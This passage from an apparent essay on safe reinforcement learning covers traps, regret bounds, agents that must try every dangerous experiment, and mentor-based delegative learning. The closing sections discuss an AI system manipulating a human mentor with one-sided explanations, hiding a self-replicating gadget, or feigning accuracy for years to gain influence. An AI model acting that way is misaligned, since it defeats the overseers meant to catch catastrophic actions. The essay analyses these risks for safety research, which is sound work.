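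Resets are realistic in a video game or a simulator, and nearly so for a company that can replace a broken delivery drone, but not when what is lost can't be replaced. Kosoy's examples are a spaceship, surgery and rescue work, which a simulator can't reproduce in every physical detail. Plaut and colleagues add that even if developers train an agent where every error is recoverable, a sufficiently general agent will meet new situations after release.

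The no-traps assumption is false for tasks in which a patient can die. An algorithm whose proof relies on that assumption may be more dangerous than one with no proof. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed for sublinear regret in broad enough classes eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they never stop exploring.

### Agents that must try everything

A designer could ask for a weaker guarantee than low regret. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment in the class, its expected value from its current position approaches the best value available from there. Because the comparison starts from the current position, it ignores any damage the agent has already done. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) points out that an agent counts as asymptotically optimal even if it kills itself on the first step and receives a reward of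 0 from then on, whatever it does.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that even this modest requirement is dangerous. Their class contains every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate, and they assume that the true environment has no Heaven, meaning no course of action brings the agent's value arbitrarily close to the maximum. If an agent meets the requirement under these conditions, then with probability 1 every event, including the agent's destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible to it.

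To illustrate the proof, suppose the warehouse has a loading dock, and driving off its edge wrecks the robot 1% of the time. The robot has driven off six times, survived, gained nothing, and now stays away. Now imagine an environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the robot drives off the edge a seventh time, and from then on gives the maximum reward at every step.

1. A program for the real environment needs only a short addition to describe the imaginary one, so the imaginary one is also in the class.
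2. As long as the robot stays away from the edge, it sees the same things and behaves in the same way in both.
3. In the imaginary environment, the robot could get the maximum value by driving off once more. Because the real environment has no Heaven, the value of what the robot actually does stays below the maximum by some fixed amount.
4. The robot therefore isn't asymptotically optimal in the imaginary environment, which contradicts the requirement.

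The same argument applies to the eighth drive and every later one. An asymptotically optimal robot must therefore drive off the edge infinitely often, unless it can no longer do so. If each drive has a 1% chance of destroying the robot, it has a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000 drives. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* had already observed that such an agent has to explore every trap in case it contains hidden treasure.

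The robot might survive if someone puts up a railing. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer destroy itself "incapacitated", because they think a capable agent in the real world would have to lose many other abilities before losing that one. The word doesn't really suit a robot behind a railing. But the theorem covers every event, not only the robot's destruction, so if the robot keeps having chances to run over a coworker, it will eventually do so.

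Three asymptotically optimal agents that Cohen and colleagues review, including posterior sampling, try everything even in environments that contain a Heaven. Posterior sampling is asymptotically optimal only on average over time, so its result is slightly weaker: an event happens unless the opportunities for it become rare.

The theorem doesn't show how soon an agent will reach the dangerous experiments, so it might work for 20 years without trying them. The theorem also depends on a very broad class of environments, which must include ones with a Heaven at the bottom of the loading dock. A designer could leave such environments out, but the agent would then no longer be guaranteed to adapt to any computable world.

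A Bayes-optimal agent can avoid irreversible mistakes because it can stop exploring. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, the first action always gives a reward of 0.5. The second either gives 0 forever, with a prior probability of one half, or gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The discount factor is 0.9. Trying the second action at once raises the expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875, so the agent should explore early on. But if it tries that action at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that the action never gives a reward rises to 99%. Trying again then has an expected value of at most 0.455, so the agent stops trying and never discovers the reward if the second action starts giving 1 at step 200.

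Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop experimenting. Kosoy calls the same unwillingness to experiment "Bayesian paranoia" when the danger isn't real, but the agent can't find out whether it is real without trying the action.

### A coin inside the environment

So far, we have described the panel using two environments with equal prior probability. We can instead describe it using one environment, in which a fair coin flipped at the first press decides which button leads to Heaven. Nothing changes for the agent, because each button has a 50% chance of leading to Hell under either description.

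The regret changes completely, because the best policy for a known environment can't depend on how the coin will fall. In the single environment, it can therefore do no better than the agent.

| Description | Expected reward of the informed policy over 1,000 steps | Expected reward of the agent | Bayesian regret | Chance of Hell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two environments, equally likely | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
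| One environment with a coin in it | 500 | 500 | 0 | 50% |

Kosoy drew attention to this in 2018. Whether a prior contains traps depends on how we divide it into hypotheses, that is, on which uncertainty we treat as the agent's ignorance and which as chance in the world. To see this in the formula, let $\xi$ be the single environment we get by mixing all the hypotheses according to the prior. If $V$ stands for expected total reward, then

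$$\text{BR}_T(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}w(\mu)\,V_\mu^{\max}\;-\;V_\xi^{\pi}$$

The agent can't affect the first term, which depends on how we split the mixture. The second term depends only on the mixture itself. For the Bayes-optimal policy, decision theorists call the difference between the two the expected value of perfect information, which is how much the agent would gain if someone told it the truth before it started.

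An agent can therefore have zero regret and still face a 50% chance of disaster. Zero regret may even require the agent to accept that chance. Suppose a third button safely gives 0.4 per step forever. In the single environment, the other two buttons give 0.5 per step on average, so an agent that risks Hell by pressing one of them has no regret, while an agent that presses the safe button has a regret of 100 over 1,000 steps.

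No clear rule determines which unknown causes a designer should treat as separate hypotheses in the prior and which as chance within an environment. Whether a new drug is poisonous seems to belong in the prior, because the answer is already fixed when a patient swallows it. But most probabilities inside a model of the world also stand for causes that the designer left out, such as the exact condition of a floor on which the warehouse robot skids 1% of the time. A designer who wanted a more impressive bound could therefore move the dangerous uncertainty out of the prior and into the environments, without making the agent any safer.

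Kosoy later used this freedom. Suppose a prior covers both the buttons and the question of which of two drugs works better. If we put the coin for the buttons inside the environments and keep the drugs as separate hypotheses, the remaining regret measures how quickly the agent learns about the drugs, which it is able to do. This is a sensible way to study learning speed, but it would be useless as a measure of safety because it leaves out the only choice that could lead to disaster.

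### Kosoy and Taylor on fixed priors

These difficulties raise the question of whether anyone should want a general guarantee. Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, raised it in 2018 in a discussion of Kosoy's research programme. Kosoy asked what assumption could rule out the two-button worlds. Taylor answered that we shouldn't rule them out, and that we should instead stop asking for optimality in every environment and build something more like AIXI, which has a fixed prior and maximises expected utility under it. In Taylor's view, guarantees across a broad class of environments suit bounded optimisation problems, but not decisions that steer a whole civilisation.

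Taylor argued that people avoid many traps by thinking rather than by trial and error. For example, they worked out a policy of nuclear deterrence without first fighting several nuclear wars. Kosoy replied that "learning" here means only that the agent doesn't know the environment at the start, and that an agent using posterior sampling doesn't need to try an action that its beliefs already show to be bad.

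Taylor then asked what happens if the agent has some doubt. Suppose it gives a 5% probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war would be good on balance, for example because war would eliminate other destructive technologies for a long time. Each time the agent draws a hypothesis from its posterior, it has a 5% chance of drawing this one and starting a war.

The arithmetic is correct for plain posterior sampling, and after 14 draws the chance of war exceeds one half. A Bayes-optimal agent with the same beliefs would start a war only if the gain from a good war were more than 19 times the loss from a bad one. The example is therefore an objection to posterior sampling, not to Bayesian agents in general. It also applies to any agent with low regret under both hypotheses, but as in the two-button problem, no such agent exists if starting a war is the only way to learn which hypothesis is true.

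Kosoy answered that the agent would presumably discard the pro-war hypothesis first. The agent's initial policy favours peace, because peace is more likely to be right, and that policy loses value much faster if the pro-war hypothesis is true.

This step fails if the agent updates only by Bayes' rule. In peacetime, two hypotheses that differ only about the effects of war predict the same observations, so the 5% probability doesn't change. The agent can't observe the value it would be losing if war were good.

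Kosoy then sketched a different rule, an "optimistic" prior that gives less weight to hypotheses under which the agent's own policy does badly. The policy and the weights depend on each other, so one has to solve for both together. For example, suppose the agent multiplies each weight by $e^{-3\times\text{regret}}$, and keeping the peace has a regret of 1 if war is good and 0 if it is bad. The weight on the pro-war hypothesis then falls from 5% to about 0.3%.

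But this rule favours whichever hypothesis started with more weight. If the prior had given 95% to the pro-war hypothesis, the agent would have planned for war and discarded the hypothesis that war is a catastrophe. The rule prevents a disaster only if the prior was already roughly right, and a good prior is what Taylor was asking for. Taylor called the proposal a hack. It assumes that the world is favourable to the agent in some general, magical way. Taylor compared this to assuming that things tend to end up lower than expected instead of having a theory of gravity.

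Kosoy had a better argument for wanting some general guarantee, and it built on the complaint that Bayes-optimal agents are only good on average. Intelligent animals do well in this particular world, and Kosoy argued that if this is a coincidence, the theory leaves out something about intelligence. Taylor replied that evolution selects the priors that work from among many, but conceded that Bayesian theory alone can't explain why there is a *simple* prior that works here.

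Both were right about this, but it doesn't help much with safety. An explanation of why existing minds succeed covers only the survivors. Evolution could continue after many lineages with bad priors died out, and selection can't have prepared the remaining ones for dangers that none of their ancestors met. Someone who has one attempt at building a powerful system can't find a good prior through this kind of trial and error.

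The agent Taylor prefers comes with no guarantee about the actual world until someone has the right prior and reasons to trust it. Taylor acknowledged that specifying this prior directly seems hard, and hoped that learning theory might give researchers some intuitions about which one to use.

### Whether the world is favourable to learners

Even if no agent can learn in every possible world, ours may be one of the easier ones. Kosoy suggested that humanity has avoided fatal traps mainly because they are hard to reach. One person or a small group can seldom do something that ruins everyone, and large numbers of people rarely coordinate on an untested course. On this view, history resembles episodic learning, with each human life as an episode.

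Kosoy pointed to early experiments with electricity, magnetism and chemical reactions. The experimenters didn't know enough physics to be sure they wouldn't destroy the world, but they had few other ways to make progress. Serious worries of this kind came later, as when Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. By then, physicists knew enough to identify a specific danger and investigate it.

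Kosoy proposed a more precise assumption along these lines. It involves a series of learners, each more powerful than the last, such as evolution, humanity and then AI. The first rarely falls into traps, even though it starts out ignorant. The second rarely does either, once it accounts for what the first observed, and so on. In such a world, learners can explore each new layer of reality safely after studying the previous ones.

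A small change to the panel shows why this could work. Suppose a label on the back identifies the button that leads to Heaven, and reading it takes one step. Both environments still contain a trap, but an agent that reads the label first has a regret of only 1 in either environment. Low regret depends on whether the agent can get the information before it has to make the irreversible choice.

Kosoy later described a procedure for worlds like this, called an *expanding safety envelope*. For each hypothesis, the designer lists some actions that would be safe if it were true. The agent takes only actions that are listed for every hypothesis it still considers possible. As its observations rule out hypotheses, more actions may become permitted. A computer can check in advance, in a reasonable amount of time, whether the agent will ever run out of permitted actions. Kosoy summarises the principle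 as being optimistic about uncertainty that can be resolved with little loss and pessimistic about uncertainty that would take a large loss to resolve.

Liaw and Plaut make a different favourability assumption, that similar situations have similar results. Their agent starts with a policy that works in familiar situations, and commits only when the situation is familiar enough and the evidence doesn't already show that committing does harm. Its regret is sublinear when situations are drawn independently from any fixed distribution. However, the regret bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation, so they consider it most meaningful when there are few.

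*Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* identifies traps as the source of the difficulty for countable classes of environments. It proves that if every environment in such a class meets a condition called *value-stability*, a single policy can achieve the best possible value in all of them.

The argument depends on whether our world meets any such condition. Taylor doubted that it does, arguing that most species have gone extinct and that fully exploring humanity's current layer would include starting nuclear wars to test theories of deterrence. Kosoy replied that exploring in layers would rule out such a test, because people already know enough to avoid it. They also disagreed about chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer. Taylor saw them as a trap that people avoided through scientific knowledge no one could have gained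 alone in a lifetime. Kosoy pointed out that governments acted only after some of the damage was apparent, so the case shows little about dangers that people have to handle correctly the first time.

Taylor seems to have the better case about powerful AI. The historical record is weak evidence because nobody would be here to discuss it if humanity had fallen into a fatal trap. More importantly, the reasons for optimism depend on each actor being weak. Kosoy later attributed the safety of evolution and early civilisation to locality and thermodynamics, since random actions seldom cause irreversible global damage. A powerful AI system wouldn't act at random, and it might affect the whole world at once. Kosoy acknowledged from the start that the hypothesis doesn't bode well for surviving AI.

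A favourability assumption can also be trivial. If we assume only that some basic policy avoids all traps, we can choose the learning algorithm itself as that policy, and the assumption then holds for every class the algorithm can learn. The assumption is informative only if it restricts the basic policy, for example to one that needs little computation.

### A certificate relative to the agent's beliefs

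Kosoy later separated several reasons for wanting a regret bound, because each needs a different substitute when there are traps. One reason is to define intelligence, and a bound used this way should explain why agents succeed in the real world. For this purpose, Kosoy instead proposes an agent that starts from a safe baseline policy and improves on it. An AI system could get such a baseline by imitating people.

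As a certificate of safety, the bound has to be subjective, meaning relative to the agent's own beliefs. One natural version limits how much less reward a policy $\pi$ can expect, under those beliefs, than the Bayes-optimal policy:

$$V_\xi^{\text{Bayes}}-V_\xi^{\pi}\;\le\;\varepsilon$$

Both terms depend only on the mixture $\xi$, so the designer can't improve the result by splitting the prior differently. An agent can also satisfy the inequality when there are traps, because it no longer has to match a policy chosen with knowledge of the true environment.

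Finding the Bayes-optimal policy when there are traps is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the number of states, actions and hypotheses. Posterior sampling is an efficient approximation only when there are no traps. For problems with traps, Kosoy wants an efficient algorithm that guarantees some share of the Bayes-optimal reward, and a proof that no efficient algorithm could guarantee much more, but has only speculated about how to find one.

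Even an exact solution would certify only that the agent acts well by its own lights. On the panel with two buttons, every policy that presses one satisfies the inequality with $\varepsilon=0$, and has a 50% chance of going to Hell. A certificate of safety would also have to show that the agent's beliefs make disaster unlikely:

$$\sum_\mu w(\mu)\,\Pr{}_\mu^{\pi}(\text{disaster})\;\le\;\delta$$

This has the same form as a Bayesian regret bound, so we can again drop every term except the true environment's. The probability of disaster in the actual world is therefore at most $\delta/w(\mu^*)$. If $\delta$ is one in a million and the prior gives the true environment a probability of 0.001, the actual risk is at most 0.1%. If the prior gives the true environment a probability below one in a million, the bound exceeds 100% and is vacuous.

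A subjective certificate is therefore only as reliable as the prior, but it can have very strong evidence behind it when the prior reflects what people already know about a danger. In the panel example, no amount of computation will bring $\delta$ below one half, so the agent needs help from someone who already knows which button leads to Hell.

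## Learning from a mentor who avoids irreversible mistakes

No policy can do well on the two-button panel without help, but the problem becomes easy if the agent can let someone who knows the right button press it once while the agent watches. Kosoy turned this idea into an algorithm called *delegative reinforcement learning*. At each step, the agent either acts or lets a *mentor* (Kosoy says "advisor") take one action in its place and observes the mentor's action and its result.

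The mentor doesn't have to be an expert. Kosoy requires two things in every state:

- the mentor never takes an action that leads into a trap;
- the mentor takes an action that is optimal in the long run with a probability above some number $\epsilon$.

The agent starts with $N$ equally likely hypotheses. Each describes both the environment and the mentor, including how likely the mentor is to take each action in each state. The agent then repeats these steps:

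1. It draws a hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it over an interval of $m$ steps, as in ordinary posterior sampling.
2. Before each action, it checks the action against every hypothesis it still holds. If the mentor might take the action under all of them, the agent goes ahead. If the mentor would never take it under even one of them, the agent lets the mentor act.
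3. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, using the result and, if the mentor acted, the mentor's choice.
4. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold $\eta$. If this removes the hypothesis it was following, it takes any action that passes the check until the interval ends, and delegates when none does.

The check in step 2 tests for safety because the mentor never enters traps. An action that the mentor might take can't be one.

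Suppose a robot faces three buttons. One wrecks it, one does nothing and one gives a reward of 1, and the robot assigns equal probability to all six arrangements. The mentor presses the rewarding button half the time and the idle one half the time. Whichever arrangement the robot draws, the button that would be rewarding in that arrangement is fatal in two of the six, so the robot delegates. If the mentor's press brings a reward, the robot can safely press that button from then on. If nothing happens, the robot still can't tell the other two buttons apart, so it delegates again. On average it delegates twice and misses one reward. A robot that always delegated would be just as safe, but it would keep missing half of the rewards.

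### How long the guarantee takes to become useful

Kosoy measures regret as a share of the attainable reward, with a discount factor $\gamma$. Write $h=1/(1-\gamma)$ for the effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks. Averaged over the $N$ hypotheses, regret is at most

$$C\left(\eta N+\frac{\tau}{m}+\sqrt{\frac{m\ln N}{\eta h}}+\frac{m\ln N}{\eta^2 h}\Big(\frac1\epsilon+|\mathcal{A}|\Big)\right)$$

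where $C$ is a constant that Kosoy doesn't specify. The first term covers the risk of discarding the true hypothesis. The second covers the loss from changing plans after each interval, where $\tau$ is roughly how many steps' worth of reward a recoverable mistake can lose. The third is the loss from following wrong hypotheses while learning, and the last is the loss from letting a mediocre mentor act.

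The number of delegations is limited because the agent learns something from each one. It usually delegates when its hypotheses disagree about whether the mentor would ever take some action, so the mentor's choice is evidence about which is right. Kosoy shows that the expected information from this choice is at least of order $\eta\epsilon$ nats when $\epsilon$ is below $1/|\mathcal{A}|$. The agent's initial uncertainty is $\ln N$ nats, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order $\frac{\ln N}{\eta}\big(\frac1\epsilon+|\mathcal{A}|\big)$, however long the agent runs, provided it doesn't discard the true hypothesis.

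With good choices of $\eta$ and $m$, Kosoy obtains a bound for each hypothesis separately:

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;C\left(\frac{N^6\,\ln N\,\big(\frac1\epsilon+|\mathcal{A}|\big)(\tau+1)}{h}\right)^{1/4}$$

With 10 hypotheses, 10 actions, $\epsilon=0.1$, $\tau=10$ and $C=1$, the numerator is $10^6\times2.30\times20\times11$, or about $5\times10^8$. For regret below 0.01, the fraction has to be below $10^{-8}$, which requires a horizon of about $5\times10^{16}$ steps.

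| Effective horizon | Length at one step per second | Regret bound | Threshold $\eta$ | Order of expected delegations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5\times10^{8}$ | 16 years | 1 (vacuous) | 0.01 | 4,600 |
| $5\times10^{12}$ | 160,000 years | 0.1 | 0.001 | 46,000 |
| $5\times10^{16}$ | 1.6 billion years | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 460,000 |

The number of delegations is encouraging. In the last row, the mentor acts about once in every 100 billion steps. But the horizon is enormous for a problem with ten hypotheses, and it grows like $N^6\ln N$. With 1,000 hypotheses, it would be about three trillion times longer. Doubling the unknown constant $C$ also multiplies the horizon by 16.

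The required horizon is so long partly because regret must be low under every hypothesis. Kosoy gets the second bound from the first by multiplying by $N$, that is, dividing by the prior probability $1/N$. If an average regret of 0.01 were enough, a horizon of $5\times10^{12}$ steps would suffice. Kosoy expects that other bounds are possible, such as ones based on the number of states and actions.

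### When the agent discards the truth

The agent discards hypotheses whose probability is below the threshold, because otherwise a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could stop it from ever taking a useful action on its own. The agent therefore takes calculated risks, and it may discard the true hypothesis.

Suppose the warehouse robot assigns equal probability to a storeroom floor being sound and being too weak to hold it. If the floor is weak, the mentor never goes in. A sensor by the door gives a warning on 10% of steps if the floor is sound and on 50% if it is weak, so each step without a warning multiplies the odds of a sound floor by 1.8. After 16 steps in a row without a warning, the odds are about 12,000 to 1 that the floor is sound. With a threshold of 0.0001, the robot discards the hypothesis that the floor is weak and drives in without asking the mentor. If the floor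 is weak, the chance of 16 steps without a warning is about one in 65,000.

Longer sequences with a few warnings can have the same result, but the total risk is small. The martingale argument for posterior probabilities shows that the chance of the true hypothesis falling from probability $1/N$ to $\eta$ is at most $\eta N$, which is 0.02% here. Kosoy's own argument gives almost the same limit, $\eta(N-1)$, as an average over the hypotheses. Once the true hypothesis is gone, the proof no longer limits the damage, so the regret bound counts the whole value of the run as lost, which is where the term $\eta N$ comes from.

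As long as the agent still holds the true hypothesis, it checks every action against that hypothesis and can't enter a trap. The probability that it ever enters one is therefore at most $\eta N$, or 0.1% with the settings in the last row of the table. This limit is much more like a safety assurance than the regret bound is, because it applies to the actual environment and to the whole run. A designer can lower it to 0.001% by dividing $\eta$ by 100, but the agent then delegates about 100 times as often and needs a horizon about 10,000 times longer for the same average regret.

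The 0.1% figure holds only if one of the ten hypotheses is exactly right about both the environment and the mentor, and the mentor *never* takes a fatal action. The algorithm checks whether the mentor might take an action, but ignores how often. If the mentor takes a fatal action by accident once in a million times, that action passes the check under the true hypothesis, and the agent may take it deliberately.

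Kosoy's proof covers only environments with finitely many states, and Kosoy gave an example of how the approach can fail elsewhere. In a version of that example with seeds, a gardener plants one of two kinds each day for 1,000 days and then harvests for 1,000 days. On each harvest day, the chance of a crop equals the share of seeds that were the right kind. One wrong seed loses a single day's crop on average, which is too little to count as a trap. A mentor who meets the conditions may therefore choose each seed by tossing a coin, although these small mistakes together lose half of the harvest on average. Neither the mentor's choices nor the garden shows which kind is right until the harvest, when it is too late to replant.

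### Asking for help without a prior

Kosoy's agent needs an exact posterior over complete models of the world, which is rarely feasible to compute. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do without one. Their agent sees a situation $x_t$ at each step and chooses an action $y_t$, and $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability that this action avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The probability of getting through the whole run is the product of these numbers. Regret compares that product with the mentor's:

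$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^{m}(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. The aim is for this total to go to zero as the run gets longer. Sublinear regret would be far too weak. An agent with an average risk of 0.1% per step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

The agent never observes $\mu_t$, because in real life we see whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. It learns only by asking the mentor what to do. To use an answer more than once, it relies on an assumption called *local generalization*:

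$$\big|\mu_t\big(x,\pi^m(x)\big)-\mu_t\big(x,\pi^m(x')\big)\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

If the agent follows advice that the mentor gave in a similar situation, the added risk is at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as good for a 3.1 mm spot.

This assumption alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which an agent asks the mentor for help goes to zero, its worst-case regret goes to 1, so it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. Their construction represents possible situations as numbers between 0 and 1 and divides that range into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section gives no information about the next.

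Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, and $L=1$. The agent has answers for at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest, so it chooses wrongly about 450,000 times. Each wrong choice carries an average risk of only 0.0025%, but the agent's chance of getting through the run is about one in 77,000.

The problem becomes solvable if the agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's and meets one of two conditions. Either the class has finite *Littlestone dimension*, meaning an adversary can force only a limited number of wrong predictions on a good learner, or it has finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension and the situations don't cluster too tightly. The rule "brake if the gap is shorter than some distance" fails the first condition, because an adversary could keep forcing mistakes by choosing gaps closer and closer to the unknown distance,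 but it meets the second if the gaps don't cluster too tightly.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following and lowers the weights of policies that predict the mentor's answers wrongly. It usually draws a policy according to these weights and takes the action that policy recommends. But if the mentor has never recommended that action in a similar enough situation, the algorithm asks the mentor what to do. It also asks at random from time to time, even in familiar situations, to keep the weights accurate.

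Suppose a single number describes each situation, the agent runs for a million steps, and all constants and logarithms equal one. The agent then asks the mentor for help on a random 10% of steps and makes about 100 mistakes. The similarity rule limits the added risk from each mistake to 0.01%, so the total added risk is at most about 1%. When situations have $n$ dimensions and the agent runs for $T$ steps, the total added risk shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help shrinks like $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$.

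The agent has no prior over environments, and the result holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. The result still assumes realizability, but now for the mentor's policy, which has to be in the class the agent considers. This seems easier to satisfy than requiring an exact model of the world, since a rule for when to brake is much simpler than a model of traffic.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

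An agent that avoids catastrophe may still do nothing useful. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could both avoid catastrophe and earn a high reward when its actions have permanent effects. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues proved that it can. In their analysis, the agent and the mentor start from the same state and run separately, so regret includes the lasting effects of the agent's mistakes.

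The proof reuses the earlier guarantee. Suppose an algorithm's total added risk, measured as a sum, is at most $R$ for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. Under one such definition, the catastrophe is a change in where the agent is likely to end up. The agent's expected loss is then at most $R$ per step from being in worse states than the mentor, and at most $R$ over the whole run from choosing worse actions in those states. Its regret is therefore at most $(T+1)R$, which is sublinear in $T$ because $R$ goes to zero.

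Both the regret and the number of questions grow like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. The table shows how large $T$ must be for the bounds to fall below 1% of $T$, again with constants and logarithms set to one.

| Dimensions | Added catastrophe risk below 1% (2024) | Questions on under 1% of steps (2024) | Average reward loss and questions both below 1% (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^6$ steps | $10^{12}$ steps | $10^8$ steps |
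| 3 | $10^{14}$ | $10^{28}$ | $10^{16}$ |
| 10 | $10^{42}$ | $10^{84}$ | $10^{44}$ |

These numbers are so large because the agent needs an answer from a similar situation for nearly every situation it meets, and the number of answers needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension. An agent that always asks has no regret, so a bound that allows more questions than there are steps adds nothing. Plaut and colleagues describe their own bounds as "only barely sublinear" in high dimensions. They suggest starting the agent with a set of recorded decisions so that it doesn't have to ask questions throughout the space. Their algorithm also has to measure the similarity of situations perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and nobody has built one.

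Kosoy's agent can end up far better than a mediocre mentor, as the robot with three buttons did, but it needs to observe its reward. The agent in the 2025 paper learns only to do about as well as its mentor, and it never observes its reward. Its guarantee therefore holds for every reward function with values between 0 and 1, including one that nobody has written down. If the designers forgot to penalize some harm, an agent that maximizes their reward may cause it, but an agent that does almost as well as a careful mentor under every such reward function will mostly avoid it.

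### When nobody is available to ask

A company that runs 10,000 copies of a system, each making one decision a minute and asking for help with 3% of them, would receive 300 questions a minute. Liaw and Plaut point out that giving each AI system a supervisor may be impractical as the systems multiply, so they studied an agent that can only abstain or commit to an existing policy.

They show that any algorithm that always commits on the first round can have infinite expected regret if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough. So their agent draws a boundary around the situation it knows best, at a distance of $\ln T$, and always abstains outside it. It divides the space inside into small cubes, and commits in each until the results show that committing there does harm on average. Up to a constant, regret is at most

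$$T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1}+T\cdot\Pr\big(\lVert x\rVert\ge\ln T\big)$$

where $\lVert x\rVert$ is the distance from the familiar situation. The second term counts the opportunities that the agent misses by staying inside the boundary.

For a million rounds, the agent needs about 2,800 cubes in one dimension and 600,000 in two. In three dimensions it needs 44 million, which is too many to visit in a million rounds. An agent that always abstains has regret of at most $T$. If we ignore constants and the second term, the bound falls below $T$ after about 24 million rounds in one dimension, $10^{20}$ in two and $10^{39}$ in three.

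Even inside the boundary, the agent learns by making mistakes. If the reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, a single experiment in a run of a million rounds can lose about 14 times the best possible reward. The boundary also widens as the run gets longer, which lets the agent risk larger losses. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that every mistake in their model counts as reparable if the run is long enough, and suggest studying inescapable traps instead. A mentor can warn the agent about a trap that it has never come near. Without a mentor, the agent has to infer the danger from milder losses nearby, which some traps don't have.

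### Whether a human mentor would be safe

All the guarantees that involve a mentor depend on how good the mentor is. If the mentor would probably cause a catastrophe over a long run, an agent with zero regret probably would too. Plaut and colleagues say it may be better to avoid applications where no mentor is almost always safe. The Golden Handcuffs agent, a different design, also relies on mentors.

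An earlier post by Kosoy, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made an even stronger assumption. The agent can't see its reward and has to learn it from the mentor, who knows both the reward and the environment. The mentor may make mistakes, but costly ones have to be exponentially rare. With a horizon of 1,000 steps and constants ignored, the mentor's chance of choosing a fatal action has to be below about $10^{-43}$. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* relaxed this assumption for environments with finitely many states by letting the agent see its reward.

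Real mentors are also unsure about the world. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that if the mentor acts on uncertain beliefs, and the agent correctly treats those beliefs as well calibrated, the agent approaches the best performance possible *given the mentor's beliefs*. If the mentor is 90% sure that button A on the panel leads to Heaven, the agent presses A and has a 10% chance of going to Hell. A comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* notes that a later proposal by Kosoy still depends on people behaving well in certain ways, such as giving well-calibrated probabilities of success.

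In the 2018 discussion of Kosoy's research programme, Jessica Taylor questioned whether a safe mentor could exist, because avoiding catastrophic actions would require the mentor to understand much of the AI system's reasoning, including its model of the world. Kosoy agreed that this was a real problem. A person may act sensibly alone but be unable to take over halfway through someone else's plan. Taylor added that the system changes the world around the mentor. If it hands over control halfway through building a nuclear reactor, a mentor who doesn't understand reactors may not know which actions are safe.

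Kosoy's conditions have to hold in every state, including states that no mentor has ever faced, and the algorithm can easily lead the agent to such states. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and the mentor would take each one with a probability of 10%. Every step passes the agent's check, so the agent may carry out the whole plan, although the mentor alone would complete it only once in $10^{20}$ attempts.

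Kosoy's answer was a diary in which the mentor explains the reasoning behind each plan. The diary is part of the environment, so what the mentor would do depends on its contents. A sensible mentor would never start building a reactor before reading an explanation of how it works. Starting to build one therefore fails the agent's check until the diary contains such an explanation, so the agent has to write it first.

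Taylor replied that this is essentially the same as transparency, the requirement that people be able to understand what a system is doing and why. Kosoy accepted the comparison but found it interesting that transparency would follow from the learning setup, without a separate technique. Taylor still seems right to me about where the difficulty lies. The diary makes the mentor safe only if its explanations are accurate and complete enough to act on, and getting such explanations from a capable system is a large part of the goal of transparency research.

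Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, raised a similar worry that the system might build a complicated gadget that is really a self-replicating robot, and the mentor might not notice. Kosoy replied that a careful mentor doesn't do complicated things without understanding them, and that the system could write only explanations the mentor might have produced. But Kosoy conceded that this doesn't fully prevent manipulation, because the system could write every argument for a plan and none against it. Kosoy hoped to address this by having AI systems debate each other's arguments. If a one-sided diary can persuade the mentor to take a fatal action, even occasionally, the first of Kosoy's two conditions is false and the safety proof no longer applies.

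Shah also doubted that a powerful system would cause a catastrophe by accident, and worried more about one that works against people on purpose. Kosoy thought the same method could handle many such cases. For example, one of the agent's hypotheses might predict everything correctly for years in order to gain influence, and then recommend a disastrous action. Its prediction of what the mentor would do would then differ from that of the true hypothesis, so the agent would delegate, and the mentor's choice would count as evidence against the deceptive hypothesis. This works if the agent still holds the true hypothesis and the mentor can recognize the disaster.

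When Shah asked whether any of this was safer than having a person review every action, Kosoy said that the current version was more or less a cheaper way of doing that. Kosoy hoped a later version would limit how far the agent's whole policy could depart from the mentor's. Suppose the agent could make no outcome more than 1,000 times as likely as the mentor would. If the mentor alone had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance would be at most one in a thousand. The agent would also complete the 20-step plan at most once in $10^{17}$ attempts, even if the plan were excellent.

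## Proving safety separately from regret

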